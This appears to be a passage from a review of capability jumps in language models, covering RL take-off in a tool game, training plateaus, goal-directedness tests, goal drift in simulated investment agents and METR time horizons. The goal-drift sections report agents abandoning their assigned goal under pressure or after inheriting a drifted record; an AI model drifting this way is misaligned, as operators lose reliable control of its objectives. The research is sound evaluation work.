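In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied take-off in a text game where they controlled everything the model had learned beforehand. To leave a room, the player must get past an obstacle, such as a locked chest, using one of two tools beside it, such as a key and a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never works. On some chests the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing", so the player cannot tell whether the key failed by chance or because the lock has changed.

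If 5% of locks have changed, the probability that this one has changed after *k* failures of the key is

π(*k*) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^*k*)

This gives 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. If the player has one try left, the hammer wins with probability π and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − π). The hammer is better once π exceeds about 0.44, which happens after the second failure.

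The researchers trained small models from scratch on 9 million games in which the scripted player switched tools with probability π(*k*). The models learned to do the same, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only leaving the room then made them more decisive. They chose the hammer 10% of the time after one failure and 77% after two.

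This worked because the models already tried the hammer fairly often. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues next made early switching rare by replacing most of the training games with games by a player who switched only after four failures, too late to win. The proportion of decisions after two failures that were switches ranged from one in 23 to one in 23,000 in the training games. They carried out 210 runs, covering ten starting models, seven levels of rarity and three group sizes. In each run, they checked nine rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool.

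The results were strongly bimodal. In 138 runs, the model learned to switch tools on none of the nine rules, in 53 it learned to switch on all nine, and only 19 runs fell in between. "Learned" here means only that the probability of switching after two or three failures rose by more than five percentage points, but some changes were very large. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 points, because it had learned a general habit of trying the other tool after a failure.

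All the game's rules share the same structure. The researchers think this may explain why the models learned them together, but they did not examine the networks to test it. A model might well learn tools that have less in common separately.

### Counting successful groups

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that they could predict a run's odds of taking off from one number calculated before reinforcement learning began, although take-off had at first looked like chance. That number was how many groups they expected to include at least one attempt that switched to the hammer and won. On the curve they fitted to 400 runs, about 10 such groups corresponded to a 10% chance of take-off, about 35 to a 50% chance and about 80 to a 90% chance.

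An eightfold increase in successful groups thus changed a run's likely outcome from failure to success. Each run tended to end at one extreme or the other, but the odds of success rose fairly gradually, as they do for some skills when text training is repeated with different random seeds.

The number of attempts predicted take-off less well. With 102,400 attempts and the most frequent level of switching, 9 of 10 runs took off when the attempts were in groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 did in groups of 256. The larger groups covered only 400 chests, and with 5% of locks changed, the hammer could win on about 20 of them. When the researchers showed the model the same 400 chests eight times, all 10 runs took off.

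A larger budget also moved the apparent limit. When one in 232 decisions in the training games was a switch, none of the 30 original runs took off. Reinforcement learning made switching even rarer because it kept rewarding the key. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs took off, close to the predicted 15.1. If switches were ten times rarer, the researchers estimate that a run would need about 40 times the original budget to have an even chance of taking off.

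They also varied the training method and used models from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters. At lower learning rates, a run needed two to three times as many successful groups. The paper's abstract lists model size among the things that shift the threshold, but the analysis found no detectable effect of size.

In the literature on tool choice, this is the most precise account of a jump, but its setting is very artificial. The game has a vocabulary of 108 words, and even the largest model is tiny. The figure of 35 is specific to this game and training method, and the fitted curve failed to predict results for model sizes and lower learning rates left out of the fit. The researchers tried to extend the work to OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary open language model with 7 billion parameters. The model won only 60% of normal games, mostly because it gave invalid commands, so the researchers could not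 run the experiment.

### A long plateau and a surge

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) observed a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B, which has nearly 50 times as many parameters as the largest model in the chest game. Their tasks were programming puzzles, so the results concern problem-solving more than tool use. The puzzles come from *Manufactoria*, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a small programming language for the factories so that the model could not have seen solutions in its training text.

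In the main set of puzzles, the factory must accept robots whose tape contains a given sequence of colours. Even with 128 attempts per puzzle, the original model never wrote a program that passed all the tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, as expected when every group of attempts fails.

Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the share of tests each program passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and levelled off, still writing almost no fully correct programs. From that point, they went back to rewarding only programs that passed every test. Fewer than 1% of programs were correct for about 450 steps, and then the rate surged to nearly 100%.

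During the plateau, the model probably had some correct programs to learn from. Each step contained 768 attempts, or about 346,000 over 450 steps. A success rate of one in a thousand would look like zero on a chart but would still produce about 350 correct programs.

All-or-nothing scoring must make the surge look steeper. But in reinforcement learning the score is also the reward, so changing it changes what the model learns. Rewarding partial success produced steady progress that stopped early. After this warm-up, rewarding only complete success produced a surge and near-perfect results.

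The surge bears on whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that it mostly makes a model's existing solutions more frequent, because the original model can solve just as many problems if it gets enough attempts. Sun and colleagues see their result as evidence against this, since 128 attempts before training had produced no solutions. But the original model might still have found a solution once in 100,000 attempts, in which case training only made that solution more frequent. In practice, this would differ little from adding a new ability, because a model that succeeds so rarely is of little use until someone trains it.

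The method failed on a harder set of puzzles, where the model never produced a correct program even with partial credit. The choice of earlier practice also mattered. The model mastered the main set after training on puzzles about matching patterns, but not after training on equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers. Neither the model's size nor the difficulty of the practice puzzles explains that difference.

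### When progress is steady and when it jumps

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of these plateaus. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer.) The paper analyses a very simple transformer that must apply *L* instructions in order. The transformer can already carry out each instruction but has to learn which one comes next, and it is rewarded only if the final result is right.

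They show that the training signal from tasks of length *L* is roughly proportional to

Δ^*L* × (1 − Δ)

where Δ is the probability of the correct next result minus that of an unrelated wrong one. Once the model is fairly good, Δ is close to its step accuracy. For ten-step tasks, the signal is about 70 times stronger at Δ = 0.9 than at Δ = 0.5. It fades again as Δ approaches 1, because little is left to learn.

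Δ^*L* resembles the *p*^*L* of Schaeffer and colleagues, which affected only the score. But Δ^*L* also weakens training when the reward depends on the final answer. Step accuracy can then stall for a long time and rise quickly later, so fairer scoring would not remove the jump.

Most training sets mix easy and hard tasks, and learning the easy ones can get the model past the stall. Suppose training on short tasks has raised accuracy on each step to 0.8. A 15-step task then succeeds about 3.5% of the time, often enough to learn from, while a 35-step task succeeds about once in 2,500 attempts. Huang and colleagues prove that if each level of difficulty is only a moderate multiple of the one before, progress on one level starts to help the next before the first is fully learned. Training then moves steadily from easy to hard without anyone arranging the tasks in order, which is the "implicit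 curriculum" of the title. If the gaps are large, the easier tasks are almost fully learned and provide little further signal by the time the harder ones provide any. The model then spends a long time on a plateau before mastering the next level quickly.

They tested this on two language models using multiplication. The smaller one, with 1.5 billion parameters, learned to multiply three- or four-digit numbers when it trained on one length at a time, but its accuracy on five-digit numbers stayed at zero for 1,000 updates. The larger one, with 4 billion, learned four, five and six digits. When both models trained on a mixture of lengths that were close together, such as every length from three to nine digits, they learned them one after another and reached some accuracy even on the longest. They took much longer to learn the next length when the lengths were far apart, such as three, six and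 nine digits, and their accuracy on the longest stayed at zero.

Huang and colleagues say that these runs validate their theory. The runs do support the claim that large gaps cause plateaus. But performance at the hardest level stayed at zero to the end of training, so only the mathematics supports the claim that a jump would have followed. The proofs also cover only tasks that get harder by getting longer. The researchers say they cannot yet analyse planning or search, which would matter more for agents.

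In the same theory, supervised training that corrects the model after every step can also teach tasks far too long for a model to learn from final rewards alone. A developer can therefore remove a jump by adding intermediate tasks or checking intermediate steps, without changing the model's size.

### Model, training budget or task

Jumps in capability during reinforcement learning are better established than the old model-size threshold for tool use. Researchers can follow them closely within single training runs, and there is a good explanation for them. But where they occur depends on the combination of model, training budget and task.

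The model starts with a success rate, *q*, that comes largely from its earlier training. Size can help, as it did in multiplication, but two models of the same size can differ greatly in how often they try a useful action. The budget determines how many groups of attempts the model gets. The task determines whether partial success is rewarded and whether easier versions lead up to the full task.

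Suppose the chest game's figure of 35 successful groups applied to some new tool, and a model used that tool successfully once in 10,000 attempts. With groups of eight attempts, it would need about 44,000 groups for an even chance of take-off. If better examples in its earlier training raised the success rate to one in 1,000, about 4,400 groups would be enough. Two developers could start from the same model and end up on opposite sides of the jump because one spent ten times as much on training.

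This makes it hard to use such jumps as a general threshold for tool use. A working agent relies on many separate habits, such as choosing a tool, checking its output and trying another tool when the first fails. In the chest game, a single habit spread across all nine rules, but nobody has shown that unrelated habits improve sharply at the same time.

A developer could still get some warning about a particular action from the count of successful groups. But the developer would have to know which action to look for and estimate how often the model already succeeds with it, which takes many test attempts when successes are rare.

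## Persistence in pursuing a goal

A model can plan well and use its tools correctly, yet stop halfway through a task or settle for a poor result. This can be mistaken for a lack of ability. If an agent leaves a program half repaired, the remaining faults may have been too hard for it, or it may have stopped looking after the first few. Both cases produce the same score, so a test of persistence has to establish separately whether the model could have done better.

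Psychologists can sometimes avoid this problem with tasks where skill matters little. In the anagram persistence test, people try to make words from jumbled letters, some of which form no word, and the tester measures how long they keep trying. This measure is harder to interpret with language models because they sometimes get stuck repeating the same output, which can look like persistence.

### How much of its ability a model uses

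Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, estimated a model's ability from parts of a task and then checked how much of it the model used on the whole task. They call this goal-directedness and define it as

GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*_c − *R*₀)

Here *R* is the model's average result on the whole task, *R*₀ is the average result of acting at random, and *R*_c is the best average result possible with the model's level of ability. A score of 1 means the model uses its ability fully, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

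In the simplest task, the model has three to five simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high, and must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error, typically about 10%. To find out how well the model can measure, the researchers separately ask it for the height of a single block and record its errors. They then simulate a builder who makes errors of that size and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. The simulated builder's average gives *R*_c.

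With four blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair 17 cm. Suppose one model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm, but its towers average only 16.2 cm. It gains 1.2 cm over a random pair when it could have gained 1.8 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.67, which reflects the ability it left unused. Another model measures less well and could average only 16.2 cm. It achieves that, so it scores 1, even though its towers are no taller than the first model's.

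Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Besides the tower task, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, build such towers despite random disturbances and distracting text, and do all of this while also measuring. Most models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, followed closely by Gemini 1.5 Pro. Even the top two seemed to fall somewhat short on the tasks that required measuring, although the gap was within the margin of error.

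Ability and goal-directedness were not closely related. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building an arrangement that someone else had chosen, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement. This result lowered their goal-directedness.

Much of the shortfall came from the models measuring too little. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several readings, but went ahead without doing so. Three of its readings were higher than any block could be, and it built a poor pair of towers. In another run, on the simpler task, it measured the two most promising blocks four times each and built the tallest possible tower.

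To check whether the models simply do worse as the text gets longer, the researchers led the Gemini models through the parts one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task. Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when told to "really go for it" and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but encouragement closed only part of the gap.

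A model can still show low goal-directedness without giving up easily. Its developers may have trained it to answer briefly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. The researchers also excluded runs that a model failed to finish in a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. These were mostly runs by smaller models, and some may have been failures of persistence.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a fairly stable property. Everitt and colleagues also had models build a tower that collapsed at a preset height, after which they could rebuild it or give up. The ranking on this test matched the main one except for the Gemini models. This exception matters because they are three of the eight models and the test comes closest to persistence in the everyday sense.

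### Mistakes that fit a model's own map

A model may also fail because it has misread its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied this in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model received the whole grid as text and had to move through it to a goal square. Its moves were less accurate in larger grids and in grids with more walls.

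The researchers trained a small program to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed map gave the approximate positions of the agent and the goal but often left out walls. They then worked out the best moves on this map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

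That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often a move would fit the map by chance. One or two of the four directions usually lead closer to the goal, so a random move might fit between a quarter and half of the time. In mazes without circular paths, where chance is near a quarter, the figure was only 37%. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed map did. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity, its moves changed only if all layers were altered at once. They therefore consider it an open question whether the map and the moves are causally linked.

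The model was also easy to distract. When it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model had learned from its training text that keys matter in games.

### Holding a goal over 100,000 tokens

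These tasks are short, but persistence matters most over long ones. An agent can work steadily for hours yet gradually start to serve a different goal, which researchers call goal drift. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested for it in a simulated investment firm.

The agent manages a portfolio with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invests in. News articles and emails from clients then push it towards the other goal without ordering it to change. The drift score measures how much less of its budget the agent invests in line with its assigned goal under this pressure than without it. If the share falls from 80% without pressure to 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

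All four models drifted when the instructions merely stated the goal. When that goal was profit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o drifted most, with drift scores above 0.9, while the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. More forceful instructions, which described profit as the agent's "one and only goal", almost eliminated the drift. A test using only the plain instructions would have made the stronger models look worse at keeping a goal.

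In a harder version, the agent first pursued profit as a temporary means to its real goal of cutting emissions. It then had to notice when it had enough money, switch back and sell its high-emission stocks. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, and it kept to its goal almost perfectly over more than 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after pursuing profit for only 16 trading quarters. Models were generally worse at selling their old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

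Arike and colleagues tested whether the models were forgetting instructions given long before. They replaced the temporary phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token, and most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with meaningless text, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. But most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

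### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under pressure from emails and news, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters, while GPT-4o mini did drift.

The researchers then gave each newer model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had it continue the run for ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted as well. Models that reasoned in writing before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. After the longest test with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did so.

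Many of the others recognised the right goal and bought the right stocks with new money, but did not sell the old ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the agent's instructions were to use its whole budget, including existing holdings. GPT-5-mini also failed to return fully to its goal under an earlier version of the instructions that did not make this explicit. Some of the behaviour counted as drift may therefore be a reasonable reading of unclear instructions.

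The problem was less common in a simulated emergency room, where the agent was told to put insured patients first but was under pressure to treat the sickest first. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, most newer models returned to the assigned order. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue may be easier than managing a portfolio. It is also unclear how desirable persistence is in this test, since an agent that starts putting critically ill patients first receives a worse score.

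### More consistent preferences in larger models

If a model's preferences contradict one another, it is hard to say what goal it could be pursuing. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' preferences are consistent. They gave 18 open and 5 proprietary models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The model had to choose between the two by answering A or B. The researchers asked each question repeatedly and with the outcomes in both orders, because some models favour whichever option comes first.

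They then gave each outcome *x* an average value *μ*(*x*) and a spread *σ*(*x*), chosen to fit the model's answers as well as possible. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*(*x*)² + *σ*(*y*)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes differ in average value by 1 and each has a spread of 0.5, the model should choose the better one about 92% of the time. The better a single set of values predicts answers that the researchers did not use for the fit, the more consistent the preferences are.

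The fit improved steadily with scale. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Answering at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their most valued option more than 60% of the time.

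Part of this improvement may come from models understanding the options better, which should make their answers more consistent even if their goals stay the same. A small model that always answers A, for example, will seem indifferent between all outcomes once the researchers average over both orders of the options.

Later work confirms the consistency but casts doubt on whether models act on their preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted values to the choices seven newer models made about religions, animals, countries and policies. The values correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit. The figure was 93.6% for Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, and 93.4% for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. The paper's subtitle refers to a "utility-behavior gap", meaning that a model can rank outcomes consistently when asked and still not work towards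 the ones it ranks highest.

Another criticism is that the preferences may not belong to the model alone. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's ranking of countries shifts with its deployment context, which challenges the idea that each model has one stable set of values. Consistency also depends on the question. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to put numbers on a person's preferences among flights, apartments or hotels, and no single set of values fitted the answers well. Those were judgements about someone else's preferences, so they don't directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues.

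### Consistent and random errors

A different way to look for a stable goal is to examine how a model fails. If it is pursuing the wrong goal, it should fail in much the same way each time. If it is merely erratic, its failures should differ. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, give each model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

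Bias is the consistent part of the error, the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is the random part, how much the results differ between attempts. Error-incoherence, the paper's term for the random share, is the total variance over all tasks divided by the total error.

For example, an automatic check on a program might score 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the model passes with probability *q*, its average score is *q*. Bias² is then (1 − *q*)² and the variance is *q*(1 − *q*), so the total error is 1 − *q*, the failure rate. Dividing the variance by the total error gives a random share of *q*. The random share therefore rises with the pass rate, from 20% for a model that passes 20% of the time to 90% for one that passes 90% of the time.

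On a single check of this kind, then, a better model automatically has a higher random share, but this isn't necessarily true over many checks. A model that always passes nine checks and always fails the tenth also passes 90% overall, but its random share is zero. The measure therefore shows whether failures recur on the same checks, and a rise in it doesn't mean the model has become more erratic overall.

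Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The random share was higher on tasks where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Such tasks also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same task. Longer attempts still had a clearly higher random share, although they were about as accurate as shorter ones.

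A model may reason longer on attempts where it has already become confused, so this doesn't show that long reasoning makes a model erratic. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, the random share fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

Across Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, total error fell with size on both easy and hard questions. On easy questions, the share of error that was random also fell. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose because consistent error shrank faster than random error, though this trend was noisy.

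In a more controlled experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The result was clearer, with bias falling much faster than variance as the models got larger. The researchers interpreted this to mean that larger models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it through a long sequence of steps.

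Averaging several attempts reduces the random part of the error. If squared bias is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, variance makes up 75% of the error. Averaging ten independent attempts cuts the variance to 0.03, which is 23% of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues found the expected fall in variance with o4-mini on science questions. But an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file usually can't average over ten attempts.

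They expect advanced systems to fail more often through unpredictable accidents than through steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, the tasks they studied had clear right answers, and they believe training had not rewarded the models for the wrong thing. They acknowledge that consistent errors could dominate when training does reward the wrong thing.

### How both findings can be true

Mazeika and colleagues describe larger models as more consistent, while Hägele and colleagues find that larger models sometimes fail less consistently. These findings differ partly because random error can fall in amount while rising as a share of total error. Suppose a small model has a consistent error of 0.40 and a random error of 0.20, and a large model has 0.05 and 0.10. The large model has half as much random error, but that error makes up two thirds of its total error instead of one third.

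Mazeika and colleagues also used a simpler task. Their models chose between two outcomes with a single letter, which takes little or no reasoning and leaves few chances to go wrong. Hägele and colleagues found that larger models became more consistent on easy questions too, so the two studies largely agree there. The difference in their results comes from hard tasks with many steps, which Mazeika and colleagues did not test. Mazeika and colleagues also fitted one set of values to many repeated answers, which averages out much of the randomness that Hägele and colleagues wanted to measure.

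A model could therefore rank outcomes in a stable order and still pursue the best one erratically. It might prefer a working program to a broken one every time it is asked, yet break the program in a different way each time it tries to fix it. The erratic pursuit matters more for persistence than the stable ranking does. The two papers still support different expectations about risk, since Mazeika and colleagues believe that models increasingly act on their values, while Hägele and colleagues doubt that failures on complex tasks will reflect any stable goal.

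### Looking for a jump in persistence

None of these measures shows a clear jump. The closest is in tests of goal drift, where GPT-4o mini drifted under pressure and the newer models barely drifted. But the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet already kept its goal almost perfectly in the harder test with a temporary goal. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted noticeably in a similar test, although that test swapped the two goals and scored drift differently. The apparent jump also depends on the test's difficulty. Under ordinary pressure, the newer models all score near zero, the lowest possible drift score, but they differ widely when they continue a weaker agent's record.

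Most of the studies cover too few models to reveal a jump. The grid study tested one model, the first drift study tested four, and the block study tested eight from three companies. The drift follow-up tested six, two of them both with and without written reasoning. The Qwen3 comparison is better because all its models come from one family, but its trend on the hardest questions is noisy, and its random share is weak evidence of whether a model gives up.

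Only Mazeika and colleagues tested enough models for a large jump to stand out, and they report a steady change. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they plotted key results, including the rate of preference cycles, against scores on the MMLU exam instead of training computation. Du and colleagues found that MMLU scores stay at chance until training loss falls below a certain point. If preferences also became consistent at that point, both measures would rise together, and a chart of one against the other could look smooth. Mazeika and colleagues also measured stated preferences, which a model can have without persisting in pursuit of a goal.

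Time horizons are based on completed tasks, so they mix persistence with ability and cannot show whether persistence alone jumps. To test for such a jump, researchers could give models of closely spaced sizes long tasks made up of subtasks that each model can already do. Until someone runs that test, these results are weak evidence for or against the continuity argument's premise that no step stands out.

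## Success on long tasks

Tests of long tasks measure planning, tool use and persistence at once, so they rarely show which one has improved. They have produced the best-known charts of AI progress and recorded some of the steepest gains.

### From step accuracy to task length

The chance of getting every step of a task right, *p*^*L*, falls as the task gets longer. The same formula gives the longest task that a model can finish at a chosen success rate *s*. Setting *p*^*L* equal to *s* and solving for *L* gives

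*L* = ln *s* / ln *p*

At a success rate of 50%, the lengths are:

| Step accuracy *p* | Errors per 1,000 steps | Task length in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 693 |

When *p* is close to 1, −ln *p* almost equals the error rate, 1 − *p*, so *L* is about 0.69/(1 − *p*). Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task the model can finish. Raising *p* from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score on a test of single steps, but it lets the model finish tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that this is why tests of short tasks can make progress seem to slow when it has not.

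Task length can grow exponentially even while step accuracy improves by less and less. As the length doubles from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16, the step accuracy required rises from 0.5 to 0.71, 0.84, 0.92 and 0.96. The formula contains no point at which the length jumps, although the growth looks explosive on a chart with a linear scale.

The formula also assumes that a single error ruins the task. Suppose an agent notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors, so that only (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) of its steps end in a lasting mistake. With a step accuracy of 99%, an agent that repairs nothing manages 69 steps. One that repairs 90% of its errors manages about 690, and one that repairs 99% manages about 6,900. Better recovery alone could therefore let an agent manage tasks 100 times as long.

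### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested how closely real models follow the formula. They wanted a task that required no planning or outside knowledge, so they gave each model a list pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The only difficulty was repeating these steps without error.

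The study tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all answering without written reasoning. Every model except the two smallest was almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen to 50% until turn 69. Its accuracy over the first 15 turns must have averaged about 95% or lower, so it got worse as it went along.

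Larger models lasted more turns, and the gains did not seem to shrink with size, though each family had only three or four sizes to compare.

To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns. When they made all the earlier answers correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100, so the length of the record had little effect on their accuracy. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the further accuracy at turn 100 fell, and the largest models were no less affected than the others. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning: a model continues the pattern in its own record, including the mistakes. It resembles the goal drift in the investment tests, where agents may have copied their own earlier behaviour.

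Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not become more error-prone after seeing their own mistakes, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to get the right result and not just to continue the text. Another is that their earlier reasoning no longer appeared in the conversation history, so each turn was closer to a fresh start. In either case, the difference came from training and written reasoning, so a threshold based on model size would not capture it.

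The researchers also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the models they tested exceeded six words, including the 670-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. With written reasoning, the limit was 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5.

GPT-5's apparent jump in task length corresponds to a small difference in step accuracy. By the formula, 432 steps at 80% success requires a step accuracy of about 99.95%, and 2,176 steps requires about 99.99%. Four models from four companies also can't show whether anything lies between those two values.

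### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, measures task length in human working time instead of steps. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026. This version has 228 tasks, mostly related to software engineering, and a program checks each result. METR paid software engineers to attempt the tasks, typically about four times each, and averaged the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model made about eight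 attempts per task, in most cases with the same harness.

METR then fits a curve for each model:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *P* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person *t* minutes, *α* reflects the model's ability, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*) minutes.

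For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a time horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. These estimates imply that the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, so the model would complete about a third of two-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour tasks. Its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop at an hour. The horizon does not show how long a model can work unattended, because METR does not count the time the model takes.

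Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to their mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

### One chart, several doubling times

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon among the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, fitted later METR data and found a doubling time of 129 days since 2023 (interval 102 to 154 days), or about 7-fold growth a year. METR's own estimate in January 2026 was 89 days since 2024, or about 17-fold growth a year. A 2026 forum post, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, estimated tenfold annual growth and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending.

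The estimates differ mostly because they start in different years, and the later starting points leave fewer models to fit. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) also describes the trend as somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. That update raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31. In March 2026, METR made a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which is about six weeks of progress at a doubling time of 129 days.

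METR considers horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is below that limit at about 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, is just above it at 17.4 hours, and its horizon at 80% success is only 3.1 hours. The increase from 12 to 17.4 hours is a factor of 1.45 in two months, which is on trend by this measure, since a doubling time of 129 days predicts about 1.4.

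A moderate jump could still go unnoticed. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of METR's confidence interval was 2.3 times the estimate, a gap of about five months of progress. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

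### When longer tasks are not harder

METR fitted its curve on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes the task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the results of 26 AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models had solved it, then let the effect of each doubling vary to fit the data.

Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold. METR's chart exaggerates progress in that stretch, which mostly covers models of the GPT-4 era. The new curves also predicted success better on tasks that Nguyen and Fithian had left out of the fit.

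A flat stretch of this kind can produce an apparent jump. If 3-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard, a slight improvement in ability can raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30. The jump would come from using human time as the measure, much as all-or-nothing scoring can cause a jump in a test score.

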